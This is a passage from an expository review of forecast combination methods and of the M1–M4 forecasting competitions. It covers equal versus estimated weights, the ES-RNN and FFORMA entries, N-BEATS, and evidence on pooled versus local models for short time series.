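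Past errors may also be more useful for correcting a combined forecast than for estimating its weights. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* splits the combined forecast's error into a part that was predictable when the forecast was made and a new shock, then adjusts for the predictable part. On US survey data, this correction made optimal-weight combinations competitive where they had performed poorly, and it often improved the simple average too.

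### How much US forecasters' optimal weights could gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the gain from optimal weights is small. Elliott and Liao studied that gain using real GDP forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters for 1968 to 2019. They collected every group of three forecasters who had predicted more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 triplets. The estimated weights necessarily had the smaller error on the data used to fit them. Out of sample, the simple average did better in about half of the triplets. Many triplets share forecasters and quarters, so they amount to far fewer than 6,648 independent tests, but the results provide no evidence that estimated weights were reliably better.

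Elliott and Liao then compared forecasters in pairs. They used a simple autoregressive model as a stand-in for the best possible forecast, to separate each forecaster's own error from unforeseeable shocks. The errors were positively correlated in every pair, and highly correlated in most. The two forecasters in a pair also tended to have similar error variances.

Equal weights are exactly optimal whenever each forecaster's error variance and error covariances with the others add up to the same total. This can happen even when the correlations differ. For example, four equally accurate forecasters could each have a correlation of 0.7 with two of the others and 0.5 with the third.

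Elliott and Liao drew random correlation matrices to see how much optimal weights typically improve on a simple average, assuming equal variances, no negative correlations and no negative optimal weights. For the great majority of matrices, the simple average's squared error was less than 5% above the optimum. With seven forecasters and 100 past observations, having to estimate the weights adds 6% to the squared error, which is more than the possible gain for nearly all the matrices. With 200 observations, which would take 50 years to collect from quarterly data, it adds 3%, still more than the possible gain for 90% of the matrices.

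They also derived the worst case for the simple average under the same assumptions. It occurs when a few forecasters have unrelated errors and all the others are near-copies of one another. In that case, it is best to drop the near-copies and average the rest.

This result led Elliott and Liao to propose subset averaging, which tries the possible groups of forecasters and keeps the one whose average had the smallest past squared error. With eight forecasters, there are only 247 groups of two or more. The table gives some of the squared errors from their simulations, which used 100 observations for estimation. The unforeseeable shock has a variance of 1, so no method can have an average squared error below 1.

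| Forecasts being combined | Known optimal weights | Estimated weights | Simple average | Subset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, where the best course is to keep 2 | 1.500 | 1.614 | 1.735 | 1.530 |
| 8, where the best course is to keep 7 | 1.143 | 1.230 | 1.156 | 1.214 |
| 7 with random correlations, no negative optimal weights | 1.404 | 1.495 | 1.427 | 1.464 |
| 7 with random correlations, negative optimal weights allowed | 1.313 | 1.398 | 1.469 | 1.465 |

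Subset averaging was much better than the full average when most forecasts should have received no weight, and somewhat worse when nearly all of them should have received some. The last two rows show how much the results depend on ruling out negative weights. When Elliott and Liao allowed negative weights, estimated weights beat the simple average with the same 100 observations. The survey data support similar variances and positive correlations, but these do not guarantee that every optimal weight is positive.

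The number of forecasters also matters. The full average loses at most about 4% when it would be best to keep four-fifths of a very large panel, but the loss can reach about 60% when it would be best to keep one-fifth.

### Objections to the puzzle

Frazier, Covey and colleagues argue in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) that standard tests often cannot detect a real advantage for estimated weights. In one simulation the optimal weight was 0.25, but a test of equal weights against the estimated optimum found a difference less than half the time at every sample size below 1,000. In the worked example, even a forecaster who knew the optimal weight exactly would need about 640 test forecasts, or 160 years of quarterly forecasts, for the 2.5% gain to reach two standard errors.

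Frazier and colleagues trace the puzzle to the usual practice of fitting each model first and the weights afterwards. They recommend estimating the weights and the models' parameters together, so that the parameters suit the combination, and report that this removed the puzzle in an example with daily S&P 500 returns. Someone combining survey responses cannot do this, because they don't have the forecasters' models to refit.

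Qian and colleagues make a different objection, that many comparisons use a method with the wrong goal. When one forecast is already about as good as any combination could be, the sensible goal is to match it without knowing in advance which one it is. They call this combining for adaptation. A combination can beat all the individual forecasts when they contain different information, and they call aiming for this combining for improvement.

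Their simulations include an example of each. In one, the first forecast uses the correct model and the second uses only the historical mean, so an equal average dilutes the good forecast. In the other, two independent variables affect the outcome and each forecast uses one of them. Equal weights are the best weights that sum to 1, but giving each forecast a weight of 1 is even better because each captures an effect the other misses. The two analysts in the previous section, who each knew of a different contract, are an example of this second case.

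Improving on the best forecast requires more data than matching it. In theory, the extra error from having to learn which of $K$ forecasts is best over $T$ periods is of order $\log(K)/T$. The extra error from having to learn the best weighted combination is of order $K\log(1+T/K)/T$ when $T$ is large relative to $K$. With 10 forecasts and 200 periods, the second is about 13 times the first, ignoring constants.

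Since forecasters often don't know which situation they are in, Qian and colleagues proposed a two-level method. It produces a simple average, an AFTER combination and a regression combination, then applies AFTER to those three. They tested it on US survey forecasts from 1968 to 1990, with 13 or 14 forecasters. Combining forecasts with regression weights gave squared errors 64–117% higher than the simple average did. AFTER alone was 5–10% better than the simple average for inflation and 11–13% worse for output growth. The two-level method kept the gain for inflation and was only 1–3% worse for growth.

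Qian and colleagues also question how robust the simple average is. Researchers usually remove poor models before combining, which leaves forecasts of similar quality. In one simulation, AFTER's advantage over the simple average was at most 0.6% when only the top 10% of candidate models remained, but about 3–5% when the top 80% remained. Publication bias may also exaggerate the puzzle, since researchers have less reason to report that a simple average did badly.

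### Shrinkage, sparse weights and learned combinations

A forecaster can also compromise between equal and estimated weights through shrinkage, which moves each estimated weight part of the way towards $1/m$. In the worked example with 40 observations, going halfway gives an expected variance of about 0.980, compared with about 0.992 for either equal or estimated optimal weights. Halving the distance from equal weights cuts both the sampling variance and the penalty for using equal weights to a quarter of their full size. However, the best amount of shrinkage also depends on unknown quantities. *Forecast combinations* describes Diebold and Pauly's 1990 version, which treats equal weights as a prior belief and uses the data to move the weights away from it.

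Constraining the weights can have a similar effect. Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025), in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*, explain that forbidding negative weights is equivalent to reducing some of the estimated variances and covariances before calculating the optimal weights. This limits the extreme weights that highly correlated forecasts tend to produce. Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, in *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts*, found optimal weighting with positive weights that add up to one viable even for large numbers of European survey forecasts.

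The partially egalitarian LASSO, which Diebold and Shin published in 2019, drops some forecasts and then shrinks the weights on the rest towards equality. It drops forecasts using LASSO, a form of regression that penalises the total absolute size of the coefficients and so sets some of them to exactly zero. The method therefore looks for the kind of combination that Elliott and Liao found optimal in their worst case. However, *Forecast combinations* points out that a weight of zero based on past data may be wrong in the future.

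Neural networks can learn a combination rule from far more examples than one series provides. The network in *The Simulacrum* trained on simulated series, each a weighted mixture of an exponential-smoothing process and an ARIMA process driven by the same shocks. It learned to forecast the mixture directly, without fitting the two models separately and then estimating weights. It beat an equal-weight average of two networks, one trained on each kind of process, in only about half of cases. This suggests that equal weights leave little room for improvement even when the rule does not depend on a short record of past errors, although win rates don't measure the size of the gains.

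In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026), weighting three forecasts by the inverse of their recent error gave a lower average error than equal weights and reduced the worst result from 9.7% to 2.8%. The weights were nearly equal in almost every case and differed more only when one forecast was clearly better.

### When estimated weights win

Small differences in accuracy have a large effect on how much history a forecaster needs. If the correlation stays at 0.8 but the weaker forecast's typical error is only 5% larger than the better one's, the possible gain falls to 0.7% and break-even rises from 40 observations to about 150. If the weaker forecast's error is 25% larger, the possible gain is 14% and break-even, by the same formula, is fewer than ten observations. The optimal weight on the weaker forecast is then exactly zero, so the gain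 comes from dropping it.

Estimated weights are most useful for a small set of forecasts with clear and lasting differences in accuracy, or for a larger set in which many forecasts are nearly identical. A long track record helps only if the forecasts still behave as they did in the past. When each series is short, a forecaster can instead learn the weights from many series together, as was done in FFORMA, the runner-up in the M4 competition.

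## Forecasting competitions on unrelated series: M1 to M4

M4 was the fourth of the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis has run since 1982. In each, forecasters receive the past values of many series, and the organisers score the forecasts against later values. In M1, M3 and M4, forecasters had almost no information except the past values.

### The first three competitions

In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared forecasting methods on 111 series and found simple exponential smoothing more accurate than ARIMA. Many statisticians did not believe the result. Hyndman, in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, quotes one who suspected that the two were not skilled enough with ARIMA.

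Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues answered this criticism in M1 by having experts run the methods they knew. Their 1982 paper, *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods*, compared 24 methods on 1,001 series (181 yearly, 203 quarterly and 617 monthly). Fitting an ARIMA model by hand took more than an hour per series, so that method and two others were run on only a sample of 111.

Simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data had the lowest average percentage error, although other error measures gave other rankings. The organisers concluded that complex methods are not necessarily more accurate than simple ones. They also concluded that combinations beat the average of the methods they combine and do well against other methods. For simple averages, the advantage over the average of the combined methods follows from arithmetic, so only their performance against other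 methods had to be tested.

Critics objected that real forecasters know more than the past values of a series. *The M2-competition* (1993) describes a test in which five forecasters received 29 series, 23 from four companies and six macroeconomic, and made monthly forecasts up to 15 months ahead. They could use their own judgement and ask the companies for any information they wanted. A year later they received the new data and forecast again. Their accuracy differed little, if at all, from that in the earlier competition. But 29 series are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and M2 tested how people use extra information rather than what a model can learn from it.

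M3, published in 2000, returned to the format of M1 with 3,003 series, none longer than 126 observations. The best published method, Theta, averaged two simple forecasts, although it looked complicated. The first forecast extends a straight line fitted to the seasonally adjusted series. The second doubles the series' deviations from that line and applies simple exponential smoothing to the result. The second forecast is flat, so the average rises at half the slope of the line. If the line shows sales growing by 2 units a month, Theta forecasts growth of 1 unit a month.

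A commercial package that chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA also did very well in M3. The only neural network did relatively poorly. A 2006 follow-up competition on 111 of the monthly series attracted more than 60 algorithms, and according to Hyndman none of them beat the original M3 entries. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, re-ran statistical and machine-learning methods on 1,045 M3 series and reached a similar conclusion.

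### The M4 data and rules

M4 ran from January to May 2018. The organisers drew 100,000 series at random from a database of 900,000, mostly from economics, finance, demography and industry. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019), in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, list their lengths:

| Frequency | Series | Shortest history | Longest history | Steps to forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
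| Yearly | 23,000 | 13 | 835 | 6 |
| Quarterly | 24,000 | 16 | 866 | 8 |
| Monthly | 48,000 | 42 | 2,794 | 18 |
| Weekly | 359 | 80 | 2,597 | 13 |
| Daily | 4,227 | 93 | 9,919 | 14 |
| Hourly | 414 | 700 | 960 | 48 |

Yearly, quarterly and monthly series make up 95% of the total, so an entrant could do badly on every hourly series and still win.

The organisers removed each series' name and dates, leaving only its frequency and one of six broad categories, such as finance or demography. Forecasters could not tell whether a monthly series ended in June or December, or whether it included a recession. The series also covered different periods. Castle and colleagues point out that this ruled out methods that use one series to predict another, since some series might extend later than others.

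M4 ranked entries by OWA, the average of sMAPE and MASE, each taken relative to the Naive2 benchmark. It was also the first of the competitions to score prediction intervals. Entrants could submit a range meant to contain the outcome 95% of the time, and the score was the width of the range plus 40 times the distance by which the outcome fell outside it.

### Comb against its members and the other entries

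Comb had an sMAPE of 12.56 in the published results. Among its members, damped smoothing scored 12.66, simple smoothing 13.09 and Holt's method 13.78. Comb's error was 4.7% below the average of its three members but less than 1% below that of damped smoothing. Its advantage was therefore mainly protection against choosing a worse member, such as Holt's method, whose error was nearly 10% higher than Comb's.

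The University of Nicosia, which organised the M4 competition, counted 248 participants, of whom 50 submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series. Agathangelou and colleagues report that only 17 methods beat the benchmarks.

*The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations, mostly of statistical methods. This count leaves out the combinations that did badly, so it doesn't show how often combining succeeds. Some of the best combinations used unequal weights, so the count isn't evidence for equal weights in particular. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat Comb, and only one beat Naive2.

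| Method | OWA | Error compared with Comb |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl's hybrid (1st) | 0.821 | 8.6% lower |
| FFORMA (2nd) | 0.838 | 6.7% lower |
| Median of four statistical methods (6th) | 0.848 | 5.6% lower |
| Best purely statistical method (8th) | 0.861 | 4.1% lower |
| Comb | 0.898 | – |
| Best pure machine-learning entry (23rd) | 0.915 | 1.9% higher |
| Naive2 | 1.000 | 11.4% higher |

Theta, the winner of M3, placed eighth in a version that first transforms each series, for instance by taking logarithms. With this small change it remained competitive, and it beat Comb by a clear margin without combining a large set of models.

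### How the winner joined smoothing to a neural network

Slawek Smyl, then at Uber, won with a method now usually called ES-RNN, short for exponential smoothing and recurrent neural network. The smoothing part describes the level and seasonal pattern of each series, and the network predicts how the series will move from there. For a monthly series, the smoothing formulas are

$$\ell_t=\alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t}+(1-\alpha)\ell_{t-1},\qquad s_{t+12}=\beta\frac{y_t}{\ell_t}+(1-\beta)s_t ,$$

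where $\ell_t$ is the level and $s_t$ is the seasonal factor for that month. A factor of 1.2 means that the month is normally 20% above the level. There is no trend term, because Smyl left the trend to the network.

The method then prepares a window of recent observations for the network. It divides each value by its seasonal factor and by the latest level in the window, then takes the logarithm. A seasonally adjusted value 10% above that level becomes about 0.095, whatever the scale of the series. The network also receives the category of the series.

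The network is recurrent, meaning that it carries a memory forward as it moves through a series. It produces one number, $g_h$, for each step ahead. Reversing the preparation gives the forecast:

$$\hat y_{t+h}=\ell_t\,s_{t+h}\,e^{g_h}.$$

If the level is 200, December's factor is 1.2 and the network's output for December is 0.05, the forecast is $200\times1.2\times1.051$, or about 252. An output of 0 would give 240, the same forecast as seasonal smoothing without a trend.

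Each monthly series has its own two smoothing parameters and 12 starting seasonal factors, while many series share the network's weights. Training adjusts all of these together after each forecast error. Forecasters more often remove the seasonal pattern first and then train a network on what is left. Smyl objected that this separates seasonal adjustment from forecasting, and that the adjustment is likely to be worst near the end of the series, where it matters most.

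Working in logarithms made the forecasts slightly too high, so Smyl trained the model with a pinball loss aimed just below the median, usually at a quantile between 0.45 and 0.49. He also penalised levels that moved unevenly, to keep the seasonal pattern out of the level. He thought the method might not have won without this penalty.

The final forecast from Smyl's system, M4's most accurate entry, was an average of neural-network forecasts. Smyl trained the whole system six to nine times from different random starting points and averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes through the data in each run. That makes at least 24 forecasts per series. For yearly, weekly, daily and hourly data, he also trained several networks side by side and forecast each series with the ones that had predicted its history best.

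Smyl reports that the method did poorly on daily and weekly data, partly because he had concentrated on the three large groups. Later work showed that training adjusted the smoothing parameters too slowly. Tripling their learning rate made the method as accurate as the best benchmarks on those frequencies.

### How FFORMA learned its weights

FFORMA (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) kept existing forecasting methods, seven statistical and one based on machine learning, and added machine learning only to weight them.

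In the first phase, the system holds out the end of each series in a large collection, forecasts it with every method and records the errors. It also calculates features of each history, such as the strength of its trend or seasonal pattern. Boosted trees then learn a rule that turns these features into weights for the methods. In the second phase, the system calculates the features of a new series, applies the rule and takes the weighted average of the methods' forecasts.

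The trees learn to reduce the error of the combined forecast rather than to guess the best method. Suppose that on strongly seasonal series one method is usually 10 units too high and another 10 units too low. A rule that picks one of them will miss by 10, but a rule that chooses weights can learn to weight them equally so that the errors cancel. The same research group built a version that picks a single method, which a talk abstract on Ecosyste.ms (2019) describes as faster to run.

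Learning the rule from tens of thousands of series avoids estimating eight weights from one short history, but the forecaster has to assume that series with similar features need similar weights.

Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), in *Forecasting in social settings*, later ran the best available method from each competition on the data from all three. They also included automatic exponential smoothing, automatic ARIMA and the simple average of those two. The table gives sMAPE:

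| Method | M1 data | M3 data | M4 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFORMA | 14.4 | 12.6 | 11.8 |
| Average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 15.3 | 13.1 | 12.3 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 15.6 | 13.3 | 12.8 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 16.3 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| Theta, best in M3 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 12.4 |
| Simple smoothing, best in M1 | 15.4 | 13.9 | 12.8 |
| Naive2 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 13.5 |

FFORMA's error was 4–6% lower than that of the two-method average, or 2–4% lower on MASE. The two-method average was more accurate than either method alone on all three datasets. Theta, the best method in M3, was worse than Naive2 on the M1 data. FFORMA's lead on M1 and M3 is less impressive than it looks, because both datasets had been public for years when its designers built it.

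FFORMA's prediction intervals were a clearer advance. Its intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contained 94.5% on average in M1 and M3, while those of the two automatic methods contained as few as 76.8%.

### A median of four statistical methods

The method in *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* (Petropoulos and Svetunkov, 2020) came sixth without any learning across series. It fits four standard models to each series and takes the median of their forecasts, which is the average of the middle two.

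The first model was automatic exponential smoothing, which chooses among versions with different kinds of trend and seasonality. The second was complex exponential smoothing, which can produce curved trends without choosing among fixed versions. The other two were automatic ARIMA and a form of Theta that adjusts to each series. For monthly series 5 to 20 years long, running all four took 2 to 4.5 seconds per series on a laptop processor.

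Overall, the individual models' sMAPEs were 7.1%, 8.5%, 6.7% and 2.6% higher than the median's, in that order, although the Theta model was as good as the median on yearly data. Using the mean instead of the median would have raised sMAPE by only 0.3% and left MASE unchanged. The difference was larger on hourly data, where complex exponential smoothing had more than twice the median's error and the mean's sMAPE was 16% higher than the median's.

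Neither Comb nor this method learns weights for its members, so the gap between them must come from which methods they combine. The four models had an average sMAPE of about 12.6, 4% lower than the 13.2 averaged by Comb's three members. Combining then reduced the error by 5.9% for the four models and 4.7% for Comb. Most of the improvement over Comb therefore came from better members, and a smaller part from members whose errors cancelled more. The greater cancellation fits Petropoulos and Svetunkov's view that the models' diversity helped, since Comb's members are all closely related, while ARIMA and Theta represent a series in other ways.

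The four-method median achieved about two-thirds of the winner's gain over Comb. FFORMA's OWA was about 1% lower than the median's, and Smyl's was about 3% lower. FFORMA and the median combined different methods, so the 1% difference does not measure the value of learned weights on their own. Still, a forecaster in 2018 could have come close to the competition's best learned combination using free software and no training across series.

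### Did M4 show that machine learning fails?

Many readers took M4 as proof that machine learning does not work for forecasting. The organisers encouraged this view by reporting in their summary that the six pure machine-learning entries "performed poorly". Five of them were less accurate even than Naive2. In 2018, choosing a machine-learning method for a set of short business series was clearly risky.

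However, *The M4 Competition* (2020) covers 61 methods, and the six machine-learning entries among them are a small sample of what machine learning could do. The best of the six had an error only 1.9% higher than Comb's and 8.5% lower than Naive2's, so their poor average partly reflects how badly the others did.

The two leading entries also depended on machine learning. Both trained one model on many series, which Smyl regarded as a requirement for using machine learning successfully. This pooling weakens a standard explanation for the failure of neural networks. Hyndman had argued that 126 observations, the longest history in M3, are not enough to fit a good neural network, but that limit applies to a network fitted to one series. Smyl's network learned from thousands of series, some with only 13 observations.

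Smyl's earlier attempts suggest that data preparation mattered as much as pooling. He had trained networks on M3 data after removing the seasonal pattern with a standard procedure. These networks beat the classical methods on yearly series, which have no seasonal pattern, but not on monthly ones. His statistical models were more accurate than his networks in every M3 category. He arrived at the winning design by moving the seasonal part of those statistical models into the network's training.

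A year later, *N-BEATS* (2019) showed that deep networks could beat the M4 winner without a statistical component such as exponential smoothing. Its ensemble of networks had an OWA of 0.795 on the M4 data, 3.2% lower than the winner's and 11.5% lower than Comb's. Each block of layers in a network produces part of the forecast and also reconstructs part of the history. The next block receives only what the previous ones could not reconstruct.

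| OWA | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS ensemble | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.840 |
| Smyl's hybrid | 0.778 | 0.847 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| FFORMA | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.858 | 0.914 |
| Best pure machine-learning entry | 0.859 | 0.939 | 0.941 | 0.991 |

N-BEATS had an advantage over the actual competition entries because the M4 test data were public by then. Even without training on those data, researchers can compare designs on them and publish the best one. But N-BEATS led in every frequency group, and two separate versions of the network scored 0.797 and 0.798, so its lead does not depend on one lucky variant. Researchers have since scored newer pre-trained models on the same data.

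M4's evidence against machine learning is thus limited to the pure machine-learning methods entered in 2018, which lost to an average of three smoothing methods on short series without explanatory variables. Machine-learning models trained across the same series beat that average, first as part of a hybrid and later alone.

### Strengths and limits of the design

The main strengths of a sealed competition are that nobody can tune a forecast to the hidden answers and that experts run their own methods. Using many series also guards against hand-picked examples, a fault that Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos find in some papers reporting excellent results for machine learning.

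A large number of series does not make the ranking certain, though. Castle and colleagues tested several simple methods from different forecast origins in the last years of the yearly data, and found that the ranking could change from one year to the next. Average accuracy also varied about as much across origins in M4, with 23,000 yearly series, as in M3, with 645. M4 scored each series from a single origin, so small differences between neighbouring entries may not hold from other origins.

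We also can't tell from a ranking why a method won. Smyl's entry used a neural network and pooled the series, but it also differed from Comb in its seasonal adjustment, training objective and amount of averaging. To find out what each difference contributed, someone would have to change them one at a time and rerun the method.

Removing names and dates may also have favoured combinations. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos suggest that forecasters lost background knowledge that could have helped them choose a single suitable model for each series. They cite a study in which knowing the best model for each series in advance would have cut errors by up to 30%, compared with using the best single model for all series. Forecasters can't know the best model in advance, but someone who knows that a series records ice-cream sales can at least rule out some models.

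Agathangelou and colleagues reran the top ten entries and examined the four hardest series at each frequency. Except on the hourly data, the ten methods mostly made nearly identical errors there. Combining them would not have reduced these errors, because they all lacked the same information.

M4 supplied no data on prices, promotions, holidays or the behaviour of related series, so its results cannot show whether a flexible model would have used such data better than an average of smoothing methods. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) later proposed a forecasting "athlon", in which entrants would face several challenges with different characteristics instead of one large collection of series.

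## Controlled comparisons: length of history and learning across series

In a controlled comparison, one team runs every method on the same data and changes one thing at a time, such as the length of the history or whether the series share a model. *Do operators need deep learning to forecast shared-bike demand around metro stations?* (2026) describes a good design, which keeps the test procedure fixed, includes a strong statistical method, and measures separately how much extra information, the type of model and combining forecasts contribute to accuracy.

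### Why flexible models do badly on one short series

Every model learns partly from noise, and a model with more parameters can fit more of it. Suppose a linear model can represent the true pattern, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unpredictable noise. With $p$ parameters and $n$ observations, the expected squared errors are roughly

$$\text{training data: }\ \sigma^2\left(1-\frac pn\right),\qquad \text{new data: }\ \sigma^2\left(1+\frac pn\right).$$

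With 100 observations, a model with 3 parameters has an error on new data about 3% above the noise level. With 20 parameters, the error is about 20% above the noise level on new data, but about 20% below it on the training data. The 17 extra parameters improve forecasts only if they capture a real pattern that lowers the error by more than the roughly 17 percentage points they add. Neural networks do not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the same trade-off applies to them.

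Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, simulated series in which each value depends on the previous three. They fitted linear models using two, three or ten past values to each series separately. With only 18 observations per series, the models' sMAPEs were 18.8, 19.5 and 32.9. The three-value model had the correct form but was less accurate than the two-value model because it had one more parameter to estimate. On a single long series, the three models' sMAPEs were within half a percent of one another.

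A longer history helps only while the process generating the data stays the same. Ten years of sales may include a new pricing policy or the arrival of a competitor, and a flexible model can then learn a pattern that has already ended. Exponential smoothing is less prone to this because it gives old observations less weight and has few parameters to estimate.

### What pooling changes

Pablo Montero-Manso and Rob Hyndman studied the alternative, one model for all the series, in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*. They derived limits on how much worse a method can do on new data than on its training data. Suppose there are $K$ independent series, each with the equivalent of $N$ independent observations, and errors scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A local method picks one of $H$ possible forecasting functions for each series, and a global method picks one of $J$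 functions for the whole set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the average error on new data and on training data is smaller than

$$\text{local: }\sqrt{\frac{K\log H+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}},\qquad \text{global: }\sqrt{\frac{\log J+\log(2/\delta)}{2NK}}.$$

Adding series hardly lowers the local limit, because $K$ multiplies both the main term of the numerator and the denominator, but it does lower the global limit, where $K$ appears only in the denominator. With 1,000 series, 100 observations each, 1,000 functions to choose from and 95% confidence, the local limit is 0.19 and the global one is 0.007. The global method could choose from $1{,}000^{1{,}000}$ functions before its limit became as high as the local one. A forecaster can therefore make the global method more complex by adding past values or nonlinear terms, or by splitting the series into a few groups with a model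 for each.

These are worst-case limits on the gap between the two errors, so a tighter limit does not guarantee a better forecast. They also assume that the series are independent. A thousand series that all fell in the same recession contain less information than a thousand unrelated ones. For a single series, the comparison favours the local method, which is fitted to that series alone.

The proof that one function can suit unrelated series relies on the function receiving each series' whole history. The function can then map each distinct history to the forecast the local method would have made. Series with identical histories are not a problem, because the local method gives them the same forecast. The proof fails when the function receives only the last few values, because two series can match there and differ earlier. Global models therefore need more past values than local ones.

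Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested this with ordinary linear regression on past values, fitted to all series together. On the 617 monthly series from M1, a regression with 25 past values beat automatic ARIMA, automatic exponential smoothing and Theta. ARIMA needed about 1,600 parameters across the same series. Nothing in the regression specified that the data were monthly, but its error fell by almost 30% when the number of past values rose from 12 to 13. This is probably because the thirteenth value lets the regression use the change between the same two months a year earlier.

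In another test, they divided the 48,000 M4 monthly series into ten groups at random and fitted a separate regression to each group. Accuracy improved because a single regression had been too simple for so many series. Matching similar series cannot explain the improvement, since the series in a random group are no more alike than those in the whole set.

In these tests, local methods fitted the training data better than global ones, but their accuracy fell more on new data. *The Simulacrum* describes the same result for neural networks, which often beat ARIMA and exponential smoothing on new data despite a larger training error. On this view, global networks are more accurate mostly because they estimate simple patterns more reliably, and only occasionally because they find complicated ones.

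Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared global models with individual local methods. They left out averages of local methods because global models can be averaged too, so their results do not show that a pooled regression beats Comb. The monthly M3 data were also an exception. The shortest series there limited the number of past values the models could use, and the pooled regression did not come close to the local methods, though a pooled deep network nearly matched them.

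### The 2018 comparison on M3

The best-known controlled evidence against machine learning comes from Makridakis and colleagues, who ran eight statistical and ten machine-learning methods on 1,045 monthly M3 series in 2018. They held out the last 18 months of each series, which left 81 to 126 months for training. The machine-learning methods included six kinds of neural network, regression trees and nearest neighbours. They ran the full 18-month test on only the two best machine-learning methods, a standard neural network and a Bayesian one that starts from prior assumptions about its weights. The table gives average errors over all 18 months, with computing time as a multiple of the naive method's.

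| Method | sMAPE | MASE | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 10.89 | 0.90 | 1.7 |
| Comb | 10.97 | 0.91 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.28 | 0.89 | 74 |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09 | 0.93 | 142 |
| Standard neural network | 12.29 | 0.96 | 246 |
| Naive2 | 12.77 | 1.05 | 1.5 |

The Bayesian network's error was 10% higher than Comb's on sMAPE but only 2% higher on MASE. Part of this difference comes from data preparation. Makridakis and colleagues tried ten ways of preparing the data for the standard network and kept the one with the best MASE. A version that left the trend in would have lowered that network's one-step sMAPE from 8.39 to 7.96, still well above Comb's 7.20. The networks were less accurate than Comb on both measures, but the size of the gap is less certain than it appears from sMAPE alone.

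Regression trees clearly over-fitted. They fitted the history better than ARIMA, with a normalised squared error of 1.74 against 2.59, but their one-month-ahead forecasts were less accurate, with an sMAPE of 10.28 against 7.19. The standard network, at its largest, used five past values and eleven hidden units, so it had to estimate 78 parameters from the 95 examples in a 100-month series.

The main objection to the study is that each network was trained on only one series, the setting where machine learning should in theory do worst. Makridakis and colleagues themselves warned that the results might differ on much longer series.

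### How much history does machine learning need?

Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) tested that possibility in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*. They collected 90 series with at least 1,000 observations each, from fields such as health care, physics and economics, and cut each series to 1,000. They trained every method on the first 18 observations and forecast the next one, then added that observation to the training data and repeated this to the end of the series. At each step they ranked the methods by error.

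Five statistical methods were compared with five machine-learning methods that each used the last ten values. With up to 144 observations, the length of the longest series in the 2018 study, the statistical methods ranked better. As the history grew, the machine-learning methods overtook them at forecasting one step ahead but only drew level at 18 steps ahead. Over the whole range of lengths, a rule-based regression method had the best average rank at one step, and ARIMA had the best at 18 steps.

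In monthly data, 144 observations cover 12 years and 1,000 cover more than 83, so a forecaster with one monthly economic series will rarely have as many observations as machine learning needed to become the more accurate method. Someone forecasting hourly electricity demand will have enough within weeks, since 1,000 hours is about 42 days.

Ranks don't show the size of the differences between methods, which were small. At one step ahead, average ranks ran from 5.11 for the rule-based method to 5.73 for Theta, excluding the seasonal naive method. Cerqueira and colleagues tested no neural networks or averages of simple methods. Their machine-learning group also included a penalised linear regression on past values, which others might count as statistical. In *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022) argue that the distinction between statistical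 and machine-learning methods is not fundamental. In Cerqueira and colleagues' experiment, the number of parameters relative to the length of the history probably mattered more than the label.

### One long series or many short ones

Hewamalage and colleagues ran simulations that separate the length of each series from the total amount of data. In one experiment, the data came from a process that switches between linear rules when its value crosses a threshold. They used 6,000 observations either as one series or cut into 100 series of 60, and scored the forecasts on the same final stretch. The table gives sMAPE, averaged over 100 simulated datasets.

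| Model | One series of 6,000 | 100 series of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| True switching model, local | 20.5 | 22.3 |
| Linear model, local | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| Linear model, pooled | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| Boosted trees, pooled | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Feed-forward network, pooled | 20.8 | 20.7 |
| Recurrent network, pooled | 23.4 | 20.6 |

Shortening each series made the local linear model 13% less accurate but didn't change the pooled linear model's accuracy. With short series, all three pooled machine-learning models beat even a local model with the correct form. Short histories are therefore much less of a problem when many series follow the same process.

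Pooling helped less when every series had its own coefficients. Local linear models then did best in the experiment where each value depends on the previous three, with an sMAPE of 19.9, compared with 20.9 for a recurrent network and 21.7 for a pooled linear model. The network was flexible enough to adapt to some of the differences between series. On the shortest histories, it also beat a local linear model that used ten past values.

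The advantage of flexible models depends heavily on the pattern in the data. On the chaotic Mackey-Glass process, pooled boosted trees had an sMAPE of 0.45, while a pooled linear model had 7.8. Few business series are likely to contain such a strong nonlinear pattern with so little noise.

Pooled machine learning can be fast. On one dataset of longer series, boosted trees took 10 seconds, while linear models took 111 seconds because each series needed its own model. The recurrent network took three hours.

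### The re-run with deep networks

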